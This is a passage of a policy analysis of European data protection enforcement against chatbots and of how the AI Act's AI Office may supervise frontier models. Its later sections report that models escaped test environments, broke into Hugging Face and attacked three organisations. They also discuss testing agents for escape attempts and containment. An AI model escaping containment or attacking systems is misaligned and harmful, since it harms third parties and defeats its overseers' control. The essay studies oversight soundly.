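Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because governments may give more money to authorities that already have more work. The Austrian authority's budget more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, and in 2022 the authority said it was short of resources mainly because complaints had recently surged. The extra complaints would probably have led to more decisions even with the old budget, though more slowly. Some money also goes to new tasks. All the authorities have duties outside the GDPR, such as supervising police databases,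 and 17 per cent of the Czech authority's staff do work unrelated to data protection.

A more convincing test would compare individual authorities before and after they hired technologists, looking at how many systems they inspected without being prompted by a complaint and how long each inspection took. Authorities don't publish these figures in a comparable form. The complaint figures suggest that extra staff could make a big difference to such inspections, as long as the authority doesn't assign them all to the complaint backlog.

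The chair of the Dutch data protection authority can't decide how many complaints arrive or how much money the government provides, but he can reserve a few investigators for companies that nobody has complained about. On 31 July 2026, Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International's *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) urged the new chair, Geert Potjewijd, to put more effort into enforcement.

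## How the authorities have handled general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can summarise a medical file, write a letter or rank job applications, whereas a credit bureau's software produces little besides credit scores. Other companies can also build the model into their own products. The authorities' first cases on such models are the closest direct evidence of how they would deal with more capable systems. The cases are weaker evidence about automated decisions, because most concern training data, false statements about people or the safety of children.

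### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have revealed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Italian authority learned of this from the press. On 30 March, its president signed an urgent order restricting OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked access from Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users there.

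OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority set nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists in full. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April. Among other things, it had to explain how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let them object, and correct false statements about them or, if that was technically impossible, erase their data. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their conversations, and had to rely instead on their consent or on its "legitimate interest", which requires weighing the company's interest against the rights of the people affected. Users in Italy also had to state their age before they could return.

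The other two conditions were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the authority.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks. The new form for objecting and requesting erasure was open to users throughout Europe, so the Italian order also helped people elsewhere. Other changes were weaker. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements, and later said that if it could not fix an error, it would keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. The age check relied on users entering their date of birth, and a child could enter a false one. At the end of September, OpenAI said it would have an outside firm check identity documents or estimate users' ages from selfies.

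### A €15 million fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. The same authority had sent inspectors to Foodinho to open database tables, but here it gathered its evidence through two written requests for information. It therefore depended on OpenAI's own description of where the training data came from and how the company limited the personal data in them.

The authority sent OpenAI its allegations in January 2024 and held a hearing in April. It decided on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the urgent order, and published the decision on 20 December. The fine had three parts:

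| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No proof of a legal ground before training, poor information about training, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to report the data leak to the Italian authority | €320,000 |

Only 2 per cent of the fine was for the leak that had prompted the urgent order. The leak had potentially affected 440 users in Italy, and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly. The part of the fine for the information campaign was almost 18 times as large as the part for the leak. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the authority.

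On training, the authority found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal ground before it started. The first draft of its data protection impact assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The authority could therefore establish a violation without deciding whether legitimate interest can justify training on data copied from the internet, a question that affects every developer of such models. It passed the allegation about false statements to the Irish authority. (Chiara (2025) lists inaccuracy among the violations found, but the fine does not cover it.)

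The Italian authority examined whether OpenAI was at fault, a step Luxembourg's authority had missed in the Amazon case. It found OpenAI grossly negligent for launching a worldwide service without the minimum safeguards. OpenAI had argued that it was a small research organisation and had not expected ChatGPT to be so popular. The fine was 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, or about six days' revenue.

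### Why the court in Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first, that the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction, and annulled the fine without examining the other nine. The judgment therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law or whether €15 million was too much.

When ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply and each national authority could act in its own country. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Italian authority had sent OpenAI its allegations less than three weeks earlier and would not reach a decision for more than eight months.

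The Italian authority sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished before that date. The court saw no legal basis for dividing the case this way. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its main EU establishment before a final decision. The opinion describes the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, which the Italian authority took to exclude finished ones. The court read "mainly" to mean that the opinion covered both.

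The court also argued on practical grounds that if jurisdiction depended on whether a violation was over, a judge would have to examine the violation before knowing which authority could investigate it. Several authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. Other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

To keep its jurisdiction, the Italian authority would have had to decide within ten and a half months of its urgent order. That would have been very fast for a case of this kind. The first Foodinho decision came about two years after the inspections, and the quickest of the three Uber fines came three and a half years after the complaint.

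### Who can still punish the launch?

Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judgment may leave no authority able to act against OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch. The Italian authority lost the case because OpenAI now had an Irish establishment, but that establishment did not exist for these purposes when the conduct took place. Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland can punish violations that ended before the company had any connection with the country, and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

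Ireland has a reasonable answer in the 2019 opinion, under which the new lead authority continues the pending case. But the opinion is not binding, and OpenAI would probably raise the same objection in court if Ireland fined it for the launch. The Irish authority also has little to gain from reopening the events of 2022 and 2023 when it could investigate OpenAI's current models.

Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations of ChatGPT in 2023. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), none had led to a published final decision about the launch by March 2026, although a representative of one authority had privately said its decision was ready. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends its timeline of the case with the annulment, and no Italian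 appeal seems to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

### Replika and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority blocked another chatbot, Replika, on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT. Replika, made by the American company Luka, offers users a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Luka said minors were not allowed to use it but had no way of checking ages. Digital Policy Alert records a further decision by the authority in June 2023. On 10 April 2025, 26 months after the block, the authority fined Luka €5 million.

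The decision gives reason to doubt how much the block had achieved. Technical checks found that Replika's age verification still had several faults, according to *AI*, the EDPB's summary of the case. The authority ordered Luka to correct them and opened a new investigation into how it had trained its model. Luka has challenged the decision in court, according to a note on Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

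The Replika fine concerns a generative chatbot and conduct before February 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum overlooks this fine when it calls the OpenAI fine the only final decision on the period when generative AI reached the public.

The Italian authority acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. On 28 January, it asked the companies behind the service how they used personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in place in March 2026, and the Cross-Border Data Forum considers the service effectively excluded from the Italian market.

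A ban of this kind puts more pressure on a foreign chatbot than a fine would. Clearview AI can ignore fines because it has no EU customers to lose, but a chatbot needs users. An authority may still need other companies' help to keep a foreign service out. In June 2025, for example, Berlin's authority reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content.

About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek without a lead authority, because the company has no establishment in the EU. Christakis and Monga point out that, under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an office in one EU country and have it recognised a month before a fine. Every other authority would then lose its pending case. A company facing several large fines would have a strong reason to try this.

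### Meta's AI and X's Grok in Ireland

The Irish authority is the lead authority for Meta and X, so it did not have Italy's problem with jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe, but in June it agreed to postpone this after intensive talks with the Irish authority.

The pause lasted almost a year. By the time Meta began training in May 2025, it had improved its notices to users, made it easier to object, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum writes that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original plan. That overstates the change, since users who did nothing still had their posts included. But the authority intervened before training began, when Meta could still change the data going into the model, which is much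 easier than removing one person's posts from a finished model.

In August 2024 the Irish authority made an urgent application to the High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. It was the first time a lead authority had used such powers in an AI case. X agreed to stop using the posts permanently, and the proceedings ended in September.

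That agreement covered posts X had used between May and August 2024 and produced no ruling on whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok. An agreement can stop a company within weeks while the legal question takes years to resolve, and other developers learn little from the agreement about what they may do.

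### Measures within days, decisions after years

| System | First measure | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | Block, February 2023 | €5 million fine after 26 months, challenged in court |
| ChatGPT | Block, 10 days after the data leak | €15 million fine after 19 months, annulled after almost three years |
| Meta AI | Agreed pause, June 2024 | Training began in May 2025 with more safeguards |
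| Grok | Court application, August 2024 | X's undertaking in September 2024, formal inquiry from April 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Block, two days after the first questions | Ban still in force in March 2026 |

The first measures changed what all five companies did, at least for a time, but the two fines have so far added little. The Cross-Border Data Forum goes too far when it credits the ChatGPT block with a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks, and says that none of this would have happened voluntarily. OpenAI told the authority that users had been able to opt out through customer support since the launch and through an online form since February 2023. Real age verification came months later. The block most clearly helped people who had never used ChatGPT, who now had information about the training and a way to object to it.

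Acting this quickly meant that the Italian authority had limited information. It sent OpenAI its first questions about how ChatGPT worked on 4 April 2023, five days after restricting it. In a mailing-list post on 2 April, Antonio (2023) objected that the order did not explain why the matter was so urgent, and suspected that the data leak was the real reason. If so, the authority cut off 1.8 million users over an incident it later rated as minor.

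This criticism is fair about the leak, but the rest of the order held up better. Anyone could see from the website that there was no age check and that non-users had received no explanation, and the authority confirmed both points in its final decision. It did not need to understand the model to object to either. It never decided the claims that required more technical knowledge, above all those about false statements.

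An authority could reduce the risk of a mistaken block by stating which facts it has checked, limiting the order to those facts and setting an early review date. In the ChatGPT case, the authority came close to this by naming precise conditions within twelve days. The four-week interruption inconvenienced users, but they got the service back. A mistaken block could do more damage to a hospital or a small company that relied on a model for its daily work.

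The Rome judgment has made urgent measures more important. The court noted that an authority that is not leading a case can still act under Article 66 GDPR when people's rights need urgent protection. Such measures apply only in the authority's own country and for at most three months. They suit an authority that wants a company to correct something quickly, but the company may simply wait for them to expire.

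### What the EDPB's opinion left to the authorities

During the pause in Meta's training, the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position. The EDPB responded by adopting Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024.

The EDPB rejected, as a general rule, developers' argument that a trained model contains no personal data because it contains only numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting training data about people from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. The EDPB also accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer has a lawful and specific purpose, needs the personal data to achieve it, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. The last condition depends partly on those people's reasonable expectations, including whether they knew that their posts were public.

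If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the authority can impose measures ranging from a fine to an order to delete the data or even the model. Before using someone else's model, a company should check whether the developer trained it lawfully, in as much detail as the risks require.

The opinion sets the tests, but each authority has to apply them case by case. To decide whether a model is anonymous, for example, an authority would have to examine the developer's documents and perhaps try to extract personal data from the model. An authority with two IT experts could hardly do this for every major model, especially as developers release new ones every few months.

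The EDPB also set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the ChatGPT investigations, and widened it in 2025 to cover generative AI more generally. Authorities can use it to exchange information, compare their legal views and agree on questions to send to a company. This can save them from repeating each other's work, but the taskforce cannot inspect a developer or impose a fine, so a national authority still has to finish a case. The taskforce's report of May 2024 offered only "preliminary views" on ChatGPT because the national investigations were still running.

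### Language models and Article 22

The opinion expressly excludes automated decisions, and neither Italian fine rests on Article 22. The most closely related finding in these cases is that Replika's privacy policy wrongly suggested that the service made automated decisions about its users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*.

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions, so it becomes relevant when somebody acts on a model's output. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone has produced a false statement, but it hasn't refused that person anything. If an employer asks a language model to rank 400 job applications and reads only the top 20, however, the other 380 applicants are rejected without anyone considering their applications. Because the employer is the controller, a complaint would probably reach the authority as an ordinary recruitment dispute and might not mention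 a language model.

An AI company can also make such decisions itself, for instance if its software closes the account of a customer who depends on the service for work. That case would look much like the one against Uber.

The existing rulings would help an authority with the ranked applications. Under SCHUFA, the ranking could count as the decision because the employer relies on it so heavily. Explaining the ranking would be harder. A credit bureau can list the factors in its score and their weights, but a language model asked why it ranked someone 230th may give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it arrived at the ranking. The authority could instead change one detail of the application, such as the applicant's age, run it through the model many times and see whether the ranking changes. It would need the same version of the model and the employer's exact instructions, but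 the developer may have replaced that version by the time the complaint arrives.

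## Does the record predict oversight of more capable AI?

An employer who lets a language model rank job applications will soon have to comply with the AI Act as well as data protection law, even if a person makes the final choice. The Act divides supervision between national authorities and the European Commission. The national authorities will resemble today's data protection authorities in most relevant ways, so the enforcement record is a good guide to how they will perform. It is a much weaker guide to how the Commission's AI Office will supervise the companies that build the most capable models.

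### National authorities and the AI Office

The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including credit scoring, recruitment, university admissions and the management of workers. Many Article 22 cases concern these same uses. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority to check high-risk systems. Financial supervisors will normally do this for banks, and data protection authorities for several uses by police, border agencies and courts. Governments can choose which authorities check the other systems.

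Denmark gave its data protection authority a share of AI oversight in 2025, Ireland divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators, and Spain set up a new agency. In September 2025 Italy chose its cybersecurity and digital agencies over its data protection authority, the Garante, although few European regulators have published as much as the Garante about inspecting automated decisions. The Garante can still apply the GDPR to the same systems, so an Italian delivery company may have to answer to two regulators.

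The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, compared with €400 million under the GDPR.

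The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, policy officers and administrators. That is about half the staff that the Dutch and Irish data protection authorities each planned to have in 2024. The AI Office's staff may have grown since it gained its new powers.

National authorities were also supposed to start enforcing the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) explains that lawmakers separated this proposal from the planned changes to the GDPR because the deadline was so close. Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on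 29 June. The Commission's proposal set the start at 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It will therefore be some time before there is a record of how national authorities enforce these duties.

### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office already has a difficult case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

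Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had begun using its powers within ten weeks of getting them.

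Formal investigations may follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Authorities enforcing Article 22 have faced a similar obstacle, because they must show that a decision was "solely" automated before they can object to anything else about it. In the SCHUFA case, the woman waited more than five years after her complaint for the Court of Justice to rule on whether a score counts as a decision.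 A dispute over the research exemption could take as long if it reaches the same court.

### Finding violations

The best-supported reason to expect weak enforcement by national authorities is that people can't complain about decisions they don't know about. A job applicant whom a language model ranks 230th gets the same rejection email as one whose application a recruiter read. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. People can use these rights only if they know about them, and many don't even know about the much older right to human intervention.

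The AI Act requires national authorities to take complaints into account but not to investigate each one, which the GDPR broadly requires of data protection authorities. A surge in complaints should therefore take less time away from an AI Act authority's own inspections. However, a data protection authority that also gets tasks under the AI Act must still handle all its GDPR complaints, and may have to do both jobs with the same staff.

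Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the AI Office knows who they are, so it does not have to search thousands of banks and employers for an unlawful system. Its problem is finding out what those companies' models have done. In both of the summer's cases, the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. Hugging Face could also have reported the break-in, but a model might do something harmful that no outsider notices.

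The AI Act tries to solve the detection problem by requiring companies to report serious incidents. Experience with the GDPR gives some reason to doubt that this will work. OpenAI did not report its 2023 data leak to the Italian authority, and Foodinho's privacy notice denied that the company made automated decisions. Two companies are too few to establish how often AI developers will fail to report incidents. There is therefore good evidence that national authorities will face the same detection problem. The AI Office may face a milder version, but that is only an inference by analogy.

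### Access to models and people who can test them

None of the published decisions on lending, Uber or delivery riders describes an authority running invented cases through a company's model. The Italian inspectors came closest when they opened databases and spotted a flaw in an expert's search. One authority told FRA that it had two IT experts. The national regulators enforcing the AI Act will often be these same authorities and will recruit from the same labour market, so this weakness in technical testing is very likely to carry over.

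The AI Act should make authorities' work somewhat easier. Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, written while the Act was still a proposal, points out that providers of high-risk systems have to document their accuracy, logic, parameters, training data and potential for discrimination. A bank could use these documents to explain why it refused a loan. An authority could also use them instead of working out from scratch how the bank's software reaches its scores, though it would still have to check whether they were true.

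The AI Office can examine a model much more directly, by testing it through the interface that software developers use or by inspecting its source code. It can do this to check compliance when documents don't settle the matter or to investigate serious risks across the EU. Whether it can do so often enough depends on how many people each examination takes and for how long. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 of its staff can test models and each examination occupies four of them for three months. The AI Office could then carry out 40 examinations a year, more than two for each of 15 companies. If each examination took ten people six months, it could carry out only eight a year, but that would still cover about half the companies. A data protection authority with two experts might examine four lenders a year out of several hundred.

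But AI agents are harder to test than credit-scoring models. A credit-scoring model normally gives the same score for the same data, so an inspector can learn a lot from a few hundred invented applicants. An AI agent's behavior depends on its task, its tools and how long it runs, so a test may find no attempt to escape only because it used the wrong task. Data protection authorities have never published work of this kind, so their record probably understates how difficult it will be.

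Pay may be an even bigger problem for the AI Office than for national authorities. Data protection authorities already lose IT specialists to better-paid private jobs. The people who can examine the most advanced models could work for the companies that build them, and the Commission is unlikely to match what those companies pay.

### Slow decisions about short-lived models

The fastest of the Dutch authority's three decisions on the Uber drivers' complaints took 42 months. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release ten in that time. An order to correct a particular model would be almost useless by then. Similarly, the Italian inspectors' findings on Deliveroo's booking system came too late to change it.

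This is less of a problem if the violation is in how a company works. The Commission is asking whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of, and a company may use the same environment for many models. A decision in 2029 about poor containment in 2026 would still be useful if the company were still using the same methods.

Central supervision should save some time, but less than one might expect, because the AI Office will still have to investigate and deliberate. In the case about Uber's data transfers, those stages took the Dutch authority far longer than the cross-border steps.

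A better comparison is the Commission's own enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law too, the Commission directly supervises a limited number of very large companies. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. That was faster than any of the three Uber decisions, but a developer could still release several new models in those two years. One case can't show how long enforcement normally takes, but this one involved the same institution and similar powers.

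Regulators that take a long time to reach a decision can still act quickly at first. The Italian authority restricted ChatGPT ten days after its data leak, and the Irish authority got Meta to postpone AI training. The AI Office may likewise achieve most through early requests and negotiated changes. But such changes are harder for outsiders to assess than a reasoned decision, and easier for the company to reverse.

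### Human reviewers and gaps in the list

A company can avoid Article 22 if an employee has a meaningful part in the decision, and authorities have often had to rely on the company's account of what the employee does. This weakness does not carry over directly to the AI Act, which, as the Future of Privacy Forum emphasises, applies to high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. Software that shortlists job applicants is therefore still covered if a recruiter approves its list in one click.

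Under the AI Act, the provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it, and the employer has to organise the oversight. An authority still has to find out whether the recruiter had the time, training and authority to reject the shortlist. The Future of Privacy Forum cites cases about Austrian job-seekers, Dutch gun owners and Portuguese students to show that giving a person the formal power to decide may not be enough. An authority that couldn't check this under the GDPR won't find it any easier under the AI Act, though it can demand the system's documentation without first proving that the recruiter's review was inadequate.

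A system can also escape the strictest duties if its use is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the proposed list with cases that data protection authorities and courts had already decided, and found that it left out content moderation, online behavioural advertising and tax authorities' fraud detection. The proposed list also left out commercial emotion recognition, for which Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank in February 2022, while lawmakers were still discussing the proposal. Lawmakers added emotion recognition to the final Act, perhaps partly because of cases like this one. But lawmakers can only list uses they have thought of, and companies keep finding new uses for general-purpose models.

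### Dangers that involve no personal data

A data protection authority can act only if somebody processes personal data. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and copies only source code, the GDPR may give the authority no role. The same is true when a model helps someone write malicious software. Eight years of decisions on credit cards and delivery shifts don't show how well a regulator would assess such dangers, so any prediction rests on analogy.

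The harm from more capable AI can also be harder to undo. A lender can reconsider a wrongly refused loan, and a court can order Uber to pay a driver. A late decision is bad for the borrower and the driver, but it can still put some things right and deter other companies. If a model contributes to a large cyberattack, a fine four years later does little for the victims. Delays like those in the GDPR record would therefore do more damage with such AI, even if the AI Office were no slower than the Dutch authority.

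Many incidents will concern several regulators at once. In July 2026 the EDPB asked the Commission for a legal basis that would let regulators in different fields exchange information, PPC Land reports. The request suggests that cooperation is legally difficult even before national authorities begin enforcing the high-risk duties. The EDPB and the Commission also plan joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. Guidelines can clarify which regulator should act, but regulators would still need a legal basis to exchange information.

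### Does it help to supervise only a few companies?

The best argument against extrapolating from the GDPR is that the AI Office has a much narrower job. The Office can learn how each major developer works, follow them over several years and compare them with one another, but a data protection authority may deal with a lender only once, after a complaint.

The GDPR partly tests this argument, because the one-stop shop made Ireland responsible for many of the largest technology companies. The Irish authority has imposed most of the largest GDPR fines, so a regulator that specialises in a few powerful companies can reach important decisions. But eight of the EDPB's nine dispute rulings concerned Irish drafts, and Ireland imposed its record fine on Meta only because other authorities had objected. National authorities have no comparable power to force the AI Office to be stricter, and if it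 is too lenient with a developer, the mistake applies to the whole EU.

The AI Office also belongs to the Commission, which negotiates trade agreements and wants European companies to adopt AI. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be fully independent of governments, so their record doesn't show how a regulator behaves when its superiors must also consider a trade dispute with the developer's home country. The Commission has fined large American companies under competition law for decades, so the arrangement can work. But it has lost some of the largest of those cases in court, and AI developers worth hundreds of billions of euros can also afford to appeal.

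Another argument for optimism is that the AI Act requires companies to assess risks before anyone suffers harm, but such a duty protects people only if a regulator reads the assessments early. The GDPR has a similar duty for risky uses of personal data, and companies have sometimes treated it as paperwork. Budapest Bank identified risks in its assessment but proposed nothing to reduce them, and OpenAI drafted its first assessment of ChatGPT only after the launch. In both cases the authority discovered the problem afterwards. The AI Office is better placed than any national authority to read assessments early because it has so few companies to follow.

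The authorities have also become bolder. PPC Land calls Article 22 "an active enforcement surface", citing the Uber fine, the Austrian decision on credit scores and an August 2026 judgment in Berlin. The Berlin court upheld an authority's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. The Dutch authority has consulted the public on human intervention and on the right to an explanation. These developments show that the authorities' legal skill has improved, but there is much less evidence that their technical skill has grown. The new decisions are also very few compared with the number of automated refusals.

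### How the Digital Omnibus would change Article 22

The rule may soon change, which would make the existing enforcement record harder to use. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 from a right into a provision setting out when companies may automate decisions. The proposal would also widen the contract exception. An online lender would still have to give applicants a human review on request.

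The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice had clarified it, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. But Stevens & Bolton notes that they also supported clearer exceptions, provided that lawmakers made the wording legally sound.

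The disputed wording matters in doubtful cases. On paper, a prohibition with three exceptions covers the same decisions as a permission in three cases. But courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so a company that only just fits one of them is more likely to lose under the present text.

The Council's first compromise draft dropped the rewrite of Article 22, a change EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), by April the Council's presidency had brought back the wider contract exception, but only in a recital, and had kept the prohibition.

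Barczentewicz complains that this approach gives more interpretive power to regulators "whose maximalist readings made reform necessary", and a recital does leave them more room than a binding article. But the authorities have not been especially strict on this point. Austria's accepted that an energy supplier needed automated refusals, and Italy's accepted that Foodinho needed automation for its contracts with riders.

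For the same reason, the new contract rule would have changed few of the best-known cases. The Berlin and Hamburg regulators imposed fines for missing explanations, and KSV1870 had no contract with the man it scored. The main exception is the Uber case, because Uber could have argued that it needed automatic fraud checks.

Changes to the right of access could do more damage to enforcement. The proposal would let companies refuse requests that they consider abusive. According to EDRi, the Council's first draft was a little stricter and required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to treating requests made for purposes other than data protection as abusive. Uber's drivers had such a purpose, since they wanted their income back. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki (2026) summarises in *Digitaler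 Omnibus*, concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. If companies reject more requests, authorities will receive less of the kind of evidence that led to the Uber fines, and the number of cases could fall while the number of violations rises.

The April draft would also let authorities refuse complaints made with abusive intent. This could free staff for inspections, but it might make coordinated complaints riskier. Organisations such as noyb have used coordinated complaints to uncover practices that no single customer could see.

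None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position in October 2026, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. Its members have tabled many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy alone. A new Article 22 is therefore unlikely to apply before late 2027. Comparisons of enforcement before and after the change should separate cases under the old text from those under the new one.

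### Predictions that could prove wrong

The following predictions apply the record where it seems to carry over. The probabilities are rough judgements.

| Prediction | How to check it | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act | Commission announcement | 31 March 2027 | 85% |
| OpenAI or Anthropic publicly agrees to change how it tests or contains models after the Commission's inquiry | Statement by the company or the Commission | 31 December 2027 | 65% |
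| The Commission has not fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act | Published Commission decisions | 2 August 2028 | 80% |
| No national authority has fined a lender or employer for breaking the high-risk duties | Authorities' announcements | 31 December 2028 | 85% |
| At most two data protection authorities have published an error rate that they measured in a company's decision model | Published decisions and GDPRhub | 31 December 2028 | 80% |
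| Uber's fine of almost €825 million is still before the courts | Dutch court rulings | 31 December 2028 | 80% |

The estimate for the Commission's first fine comes mainly from the X case. If the Commission opens proceedings in January 2027 and works at the same speed, it will reach a decision around the end of 2028. The research exemption could delay the decision further. A fine before August 2028 would be good evidence that central supervision is faster than the GDPR record suggests, especially if the decision described tests the AI Office ran itself.

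National authorities will probably have had about a year to enforce the high-risk duties by the end of 2028. Italy's first fines on delivery platforms came two years after the inspections, so the absence of a fine by then would be weak evidence that the authorities lacked determination. A failure to inspect any lenders on their own initiative would be stronger evidence. Governments could make this easy to check by requiring market surveillance authorities to publish, from the first year, how many systems they examined and what prompted each examination.

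Published error rates would be the clearest sign that regulators' technical skills are improving. An authority could calculate one by running a few thousand past applications through a lender's model and comparing the results with the applicants' files. If five or six authorities published such rates by the end of 2028, the pessimistic view of their skills would be out of date, and there would be much better reason to trust national regulators to oversee more capable systems.
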